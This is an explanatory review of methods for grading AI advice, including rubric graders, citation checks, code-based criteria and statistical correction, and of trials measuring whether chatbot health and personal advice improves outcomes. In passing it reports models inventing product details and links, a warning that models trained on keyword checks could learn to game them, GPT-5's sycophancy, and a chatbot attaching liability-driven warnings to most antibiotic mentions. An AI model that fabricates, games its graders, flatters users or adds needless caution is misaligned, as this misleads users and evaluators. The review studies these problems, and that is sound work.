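Combining graders doesn't solve this. A majority vote of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 had a paired AUROC of 0.638 on HealthBench's rubrics, lower than the 0.656 for Gemini alone.

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that adding measures also makes a sound system more likely to fail at least one. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent measures, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time. They suggest limiting the gate to measures tied to a serious harm.

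### Report quality and citation accuracy

Some benchmarks already score both factuality and qualities that factuality scores leave out. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 AI systems that search the web and write reports with citations. Experts wrote the 100 tasks, which cover 22 fields.

A language model produces the quality score, called RACE. For each task, it sets weights for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, writes criteria for each, and grades the report alongside a reference report. The score is

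RACE = 100 × report's points ÷ (report's points + reference's points)

so 50 means that the report is as good as the reference.

The citation check, called FACT, pairs each cited statement with its web address, retrieves the page and judges whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass. These are the results for six of the systems:

| System | Quality (RACE) | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per task |
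|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |

The system with the lowest quality score had the most accurate citations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonar Reasoning Pro had almost the same quality score, but most of Sonar Reasoning Pro's citations failed the check. Across all 16 systems, quality has a correlation of −0.26 with citation accuracy and 0.67 with the number of supported citations. Longer and fuller reports probably score well on quality and cite more pages.

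Report quality and citation accuracy are weakly linked partly because Du and colleagues strip citation formatting from the reports before grading their quality. Even so, a reader can't infer one score from the other. Averaging the two scores would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, although three systems scored higher on quality. It would also put Claude 3.5 Sonnet about one point behind OpenAI Deep Research.

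The citation check also covers only statements that have a citation. A recommendation without one affects only the quality score.

Separate scores also make it easy to leave one out. *A Hierarchical Tree-based approach for creating Configurable and Static Deep Research Agent* (2025) and *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) describe both measures but report only quality results for their own systems. *FS-Researcher* (2026) uses both.

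### Recommendations with real prices and links

*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) combines checks of advice and sources in a single score. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to build AI tests, created the index, which has 400 tasks split equally among shopping, food, gaming and DIY.

In one sample task, a school concierge in Halifax, Canada, wants to spend no more than 800 Canadian dollars on two laptops that can run a particular game. The rubric has nine criteria. The price limit is a hurdle, so an answer that breaks it scores 0 for the whole task. Every other criterion the answer meets earns a point, but for most of them the grader also checks whether the web sources support the answer's claims. If they don't, the answer loses a point instead of gaining one.

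An answer that appears to meet all nine criteria but has invented the memory size and the purchase links scores (7 − 2) ÷ 9 = 0.56. An answer that left out those two details would score 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78, so inventing a detail lowers the score more than omitting it. Wrongly flagging a correct detail as invented takes two points out of nine from an answer, whereas a strict gate would fail the answer outright.

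Mercor ran ten models with web search in November 2025. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 56.1%, but no model exceeded 45.4% on shopping. The average points per shopping criterion, as a percentage, show why:

| What the criterion asks for | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right number of products | 81 | 82 | 75 |
| The required features | −25 | 21 | 20 |
| A price, or one within budget | −28 | 23 | 12 |
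| Links | −54 | 15 | −6 |

All three models usually recommended the right number of products. Gemini 3 Pro's answers often looked right, but the sources supported only 38.0% of its checked details, compared with 70.8% for GPT-5.1. A rubric without source checks would have missed much of that difference. As in DeepResearch Bench, the ability to meet the request was largely separate from the ability to back up the answer with sound sources.

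ACE has no source checks for food or DIY, where a wrong statement about an allergen or a power tool could injure someone. These results are also a year old. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a page with current scores for many tests, doesn't list ACE.

### Criteria written as code

A grader's mistakes affect both a sum and a gate. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) replaces the grader with a program. A language model translates each written criterion into a Python function once, and the function can score any number of answers. The code can include conditions, such as penalising amoxicillin only when the user mentions a penicillin allergy, so it can also implement a gate.

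They tried three versions: plain code, code that could call two popular language-processing libraries, and code with a wider set of text tools, such as a detector for medical warning signs. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote all three. The test was how often the program gave the better of two answers a higher score:

| Method | HealthBench | Argument quality | General helpfulness |
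|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 choosing directly, without criteria | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Written criteria, graded by Qwen3 30B | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best of the nine programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |

The fastest programs took about 0.009 seconds per comparison, making them 192 times as fast as Qwen, which took 1.7 seconds. But on health advice, even the best program was right only about half the time, and the others ranged from 40% to 52%. Tools raised the accuracy of Claude's health code from 40% to as much as 51% but lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.5's.

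The comparison also favors the programs, because it compares the best of nine with a weak grader. On argument quality, the smaller Qwen3 14B reached 90% with the written criteria when it scored each from 1 to 10. The health test used one-sentence definitions of HealthBench's five axes, so it doesn't show how well code could apply physicians' criteria for a particular question.

Much of the weakness comes from the code that Dhole and colleagues publish for checking medical accuracy. It searches for words and phrases but never looks up a dose, so it would score 5 mg and 40 mg of prednisolone the same. It also treats "safe" and "dangerous" in one answer as a possible contradiction, so a reply that correctly says ibuprofen is safe for most people but dangerous with warfarin would lose points. Phrases such as "studies show" can earn points whether or not the studies exist. Dhole and colleagues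 warn that a model trained on such code could learn to trigger its checks without giving better answers.

Code is better suited to criteria that depend on form. It could check whether a call for help comes in the first two sentences, as HealthBench requires for the patient with haemophilia. It could also check whether a dose is within the permitted range if it had access to a drug database, but none of the tools in the study did this.

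### Correcting a grader with a sample of expert ratings

An evaluator who keeps a cheap grader can measure its bias and subtract it. The method, known as prediction-powered inference, has experts rate a random sample of the answers that the grader has scored:

corrected average = grader's average on all answers − average of (grader's score − experts' score) on the sample

If the grader averages 0.70 over 1,000 answers and scores a random 50 of them 0.08 higher on average than experts do, the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no grades, this kind of estimate is right on average, no matter how inaccurate the grader is.

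A single estimate can still be some way off. Suppose the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the gaps between grader and experts have one of 0.20. If the two sources of error are roughly independent, the standard error is

√(0.25² ÷ 1,000 + 0.20² ÷ 50) = 0.029

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.68. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 expert ratings. Having the grader score more answers would barely help, but 200 expert ratings would narrow the interval to about 0.59 to 0.65.

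The answers that experts rate must be a random sample. If experts rate only the answers that a claim check has flagged, the correction measures the grader's bias on suspicious answers and applies it to all answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides software for these corrections, which requires at least 15 expert ratings. The grader's scores add more information when they correlate more strongly with the experts' ratings. With a squared correlation of 0.4, the lowest that Arawjo considers worthwhile, 50 expert ratings plus 1,000 grader scores are about as informative as 80 expert ratings alone.

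The correction is still necessary when agreement with experts is high. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent grader has little random error, so even a small bias looks like a real effect.

Comparing two models requires expert ratings of both. Suppose the grader gives model A 0.70 and model B 0.66, but overrates A by 0.08 and B by only 0.02. The corrected scores are 0.62 and 0.64, so B scores higher.

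The correction applies to averages and can't show which answers the grader misjudged. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a grader accepted too many answers because most of the examples in its prompt were acceptances. Balancing the examples fixed the inflated acceptance rate, but the grader's verdicts on individual answers remained unreliable. A gate relies on individual verdicts being right, so correcting the average doesn't fix it.

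### Errors that the experts share

The correction moves the grader's average towards the average the experts would have given, even if the experts are wrong. Suppose the experts all overlook wrong thresholds, and their average would be 0.55 if they noticed them. The corrected estimate would still centre on 0.62, and more ratings from the same kind of expert would only make that wrong figure look more certain.

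Ali and colleagues propose measuring how much reviewers miss by planting known errors in drafts. They then estimate the rate of errors that get through as

share of unsupported sentences × (1 − share of planted errors that reviewers catch)

In the pilot, 1.6% of Gemini's sentences were unsupported. If reviewers caught a third of such errors, roughly as physicians did with faulty drafts of replies to patients, about 1.1% of sentences would be unsupported and unnoticed. Planting errors can reveal carelessness or gaps in one reviewer's knowledge, but not a mistake the whole profession makes, because whoever plants the errors has to know they are errors.

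## Does advice that scores well help the people who receive it?

Rubrics and preference tests score the text of an answer, but advice is useful only if it improves what someone does. The patient with back pain and numbness could get a reply with a perfect score and still come to harm by skimming past the instruction to go to hospital or deciding to wait. A patient who never mentioned the numbness might not get that reply. Only tests with users can detect failures like these.

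### Chatbots alone and chatbots with people

Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 members of the public medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to name the likely problem and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E. One group used a language model, and a control group used other sources, such as a web search or their own judgment. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the group using a language model made no better decisions than the control group.

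The same models did well on standard tests without a human user. The heise online article *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* notes that models such as GPT-4o now score nearly perfectly on tests of medical knowledge. Nature Asia (2026) reports that tests with simulated users did not predict the problem either.

Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and small changes in how they worded a question could produce very different answers. The replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart. When the researchers read 30 of the exchanges, they saw participants leaving out details or getting them wrong, and models sometimes giving misleading information.

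A rubric like HealthBench's would miss much of this because the user's messages are fixed in advance. A model can earn points for asking about a missing symptom, but the test doesn't show whether the user would have given a useful answer. Rubrics also add up the good and bad parts of a reply, whereas a user may act on only one of them. The earlier reply that told the back pain patient to go to an emergency department but also suggested stretches scored 0.35. It would have been good advice for a patient who went to hospital but dangerous for one who stayed at home and stretched.

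The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. The Oxford announcement warns that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous, but the comparison it describes shows only that chatbots didn't improve decisions, not that they made them worse.

AI advice may help people more when the AI guides the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that takes people through set steps before a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. People who used the agents were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.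 Their reports agreed with the clinicians' ratings, but participants filled in the survey straight after the conversation, so it can't show whether their appointments went better.

### Better ratings without clearly better health

Two studies in Kenya measured both experts' ratings and patients' health. They tested AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. The tool uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it detects a problem. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

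*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to clinicians, a randomly chosen half of whom were given the AI tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later trial with 9,691 patients.

| | Rollout study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 with the tool, 49 without | 52 with the tool, 51 without |
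| Experts' ratings of the records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | With the tool, 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan |
| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
| p-value for the difference in health | 0.23 | 0.13 |

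In both studies, experts rated the care as better when clinicians had the tool, but patients' health did not differ significantly.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the rollout study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis. Seven of the study's 18 authors work there. The raters did not know which visits had involved AI, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced the results. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and none of its authors lists OpenAI as an employer. The experts in that trial also preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool, so OpenAI's involvement probably doesn't explain the better ratings.

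More seriously, the raters judged written records, not the visits themselves. By the end of the rollout study, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down. In the later trial, the tool made no clear difference to several decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotic treatment, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

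Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that the trial found a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The group with the tool actually had slightly more failures. The 23% comes from an odds ratio of 0.77, which adjusts for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients seen with the tool but only 401 of the others. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool could have prevented many failures or caused a few more.

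### How a chatbot's caution changed treatment

A chatbot can also change care by changing what patients ask their doctors for. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered patients at a large Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits and compared patients of the same physician with and without access. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it. The changes below are in percentage points:

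| | Without access | Effect of offering access | Estimated effect of using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient gets a prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Visit includes a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| Patient returns within two weeks | – | −1.2 | −7.0 |

The last column is roughly the effect of the offer divided by the share who used the chatbot, so −4.6 ÷ 0.17 = −27. This assumes that the offer changed nothing for people who ignored it.

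The changes match the advice in the chat logs. The chatbot attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to AI companies' fear of legal liability. That is plausible, but many of the warnings may also have been medically sound, since doctors are known to overuse these treatments.

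It is unclear whether patients benefited. Those with access were less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. Return visits fell slightly, but the drop was only marginally significant, and the researchers caution that it may not reflect better health. They don't try to judge whether the overall effect was good.

This kind of effect would be hard to detect with a rubric. A physician grading with one might reasonably give points for each warning about antibiotics and each suggested test. The downsides of extra testing only show up across thousands of patients.

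### Do people follow personal advice, and does it help?

In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the overall share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

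The advice was rarely dangerous by expert standards. Licensed professionals wrote rubrics and graded sample answers, and the team used these to train a model that screened every message. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. The screening had stopped these from reaching anyone.

But the advice did not improve people's well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. On a combined well-being score, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower right after the conversation than the control group, who had discussed hobbies. At follow-up the gap was 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice reported greater improvement than those who didn't, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make a change are more likely both to follow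 advice and to feel better.

This is weaker evidence against AI advice than it may seem. A pleasant chat about hobbies can lift someone's mood, and the trial had no group that went without a conversation. Measures of general well-being can also miss specific benefits. Advice that helped someone negotiate a higher salary could be valuable without changing their answers to a questionnaire about anxiety.

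Experts who only read such advice have been more optimistic. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked language models' advice on well-being above the most popular Reddit replies, including on effectiveness. GPT-4o, the model in the UK trial, beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The trial's result and the experts' rankings could both be right, since advice can be better than Reddit's and still do little for the person who follows it.

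Users' opinions of a chatbot are not a safe substitute for measuring outcomes. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their views of its usefulness and competence depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. The study measured attitudes and behaviour towards AI, but not whether anyone's relationships improved.

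### The same advice for a different person

Advice can fail because it doesn't suit the person who gets it. Putting extra money towards a loan each month may be sensible for someone with savings, but could leave someone else unable to pay the rent. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much information about the user changes safety ratings of health and financial advice. The researchers asked three leading models general questions and had another model, OpenAI's o3, rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. o3 rated each answer twice, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile written by a health or finance professional.

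The answers averaged about 5, or "safe", when scored without a user profile. When the same answers were scored with the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a low income, a chronic illness and little support, the average fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, scores stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

Adding five facts about the user to the question raised the score for highly vulnerable users, but only to just under 4. The choice of facts made little difference. The five facts that people said they would be most likely to mention largely matched the five that professionals considered most relevant, with an average overlap of 4.5 facts in health and 3.75 in finance. Kempermann and colleagues gave people a list of 14 facts to rank, and it is easier to recognise a relevant fact than to think of it unprompted. This may explain why their result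 seems to conflict with Bean's finding that people didn't know what to tell a chatbot.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scale to real conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, they could build a profile of the user from what that person had told ChatGPT earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each conversation with and without the profile. It rated about one in four of the conversations that were low-risk without the profile as high-risk with it.

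Few conversations stopped being high-risk. In India, about 18 of every 100 became high-risk and 3 stopped being so. The largest increase was in fitness advice, where the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the country. An exercise plan can look harmless to a judge that hasn't been told the user has had surgery.

Both studies used language models as judges, and neither compared the scores with experts' ratings of the same answers. A judge told about a user's ulcer may overestimate the danger of an answer. ChatGPT may also have answered without access to the earlier conversations, so some of the new high ratings may reflect missing information rather than poor judgment. Still, the drop for vulnerable users appeared with three models and in both health and finance, so it is unlikely to come from one model's style of answering.

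Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that ChatGPT's advice became riskier with newer versions, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although HealthBench scores rose over the same period. Their method may explain part of this. They scored each conversation by its worst message, so longer conversations had more chances to score badly. If each message had a 5% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with four messages from ChatGPT would be high-risk about 19% of the time, and one with eight about 34%. The researchers suggest that newer models may keep conversations going longer.

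None of this shows what people did with financial advice. There is some evidence about behaviour in law. Shah and Levy (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, document that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in US federal civil courts. That increase does not show whether those people got better results than they would have without AI.

### Why are outcomes a hard standard?

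A single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of advice. If 95% of people do well after sound advice and 90% do well after poor advice, a good result is almost as likely either way. Yet people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which is called outcome bias. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) studied this and three other biases in an experiment with 3,793 adults. AI advice could reduce such biases, but the effect depended on the bias and on how the AI presented its advice.

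Averaging over many people solves the problem of chance, but serious outcomes are often rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. To detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, n is about 73,000, or 146,000 people in total. Bilal Mateen, one of the Kenyan trial's authors, gave Michigan Public a similar estimate of 139,000.

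A study that compares ratings needs far fewer people. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 56.6% of visits without the tool and 49.4% with it. Detecting that difference takes about 750 visits in each group. The sample sizes needed are somewhat larger in both cases, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions go away by themselves, so even a large improvement in clinicians' reasoning may only slightly improve patients' health.

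Good advice has no effect if people ignore it. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the Kenyan trial. The experts considered 91.8% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice, which is what a clinic needs to know, but it may underestimate how much the advice could help if clinicians followed it.

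Effects can also appear or fade after a trial ends. The Kenyan researchers followed patients for 14 days, which may be too short to see the benefit of avoiding some errors. In the months after the Chinese experiment, patients who had been offered the chatbot still had more tests, but the reduction in prescriptions disappeared.

Models are usually out of date by the time results come out. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o between April and July 2025, and its results appeared in the summer of 2026. GPT-4o scored about half what o3 did on HealthBench, and OpenAI has released several more generations since. A newer model might do better, but Bean's results are a reason not to assume that from its test scores.

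### Do rubric scores predict outcomes?

None of the trials described here set out to test whether advice with a higher rubric score leads to better outcomes. The Kenyan studies come closest because they have both expert ratings and patient data. In both studies, the ratings improved without a clear change in patients' health, but the studies were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Korom and colleagues also compared physicians' ratings with what individual patients did next. Patients whose medication a physician had rated as inappropriate were less likely to later seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than patients given only appropriate medication (12.3%). Some patients probably wanted a drug they didn't need and were satisfied when they got it. If so, the physicians' ratings may have been right, and seeking care elsewhere was a poor measure of health.

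Comparing scores and outcomes in existing conversations could also mislead, because people with serious problems ask harder questions. The judge rated 33% to 40% of the donated ChatGPT conversations about symptoms as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information. People with symptoms would probably have worse health afterwards, whatever advice they got.

A fairer test would randomly assign people to models with different rubric scores and track what happened to them. The Google study already compares chatbots that clinicians rated differently. Researchers could extend that design by scoring the conversations with a rubric and checking after the appointment whether patients had raised their main concern and received suitable treatment.
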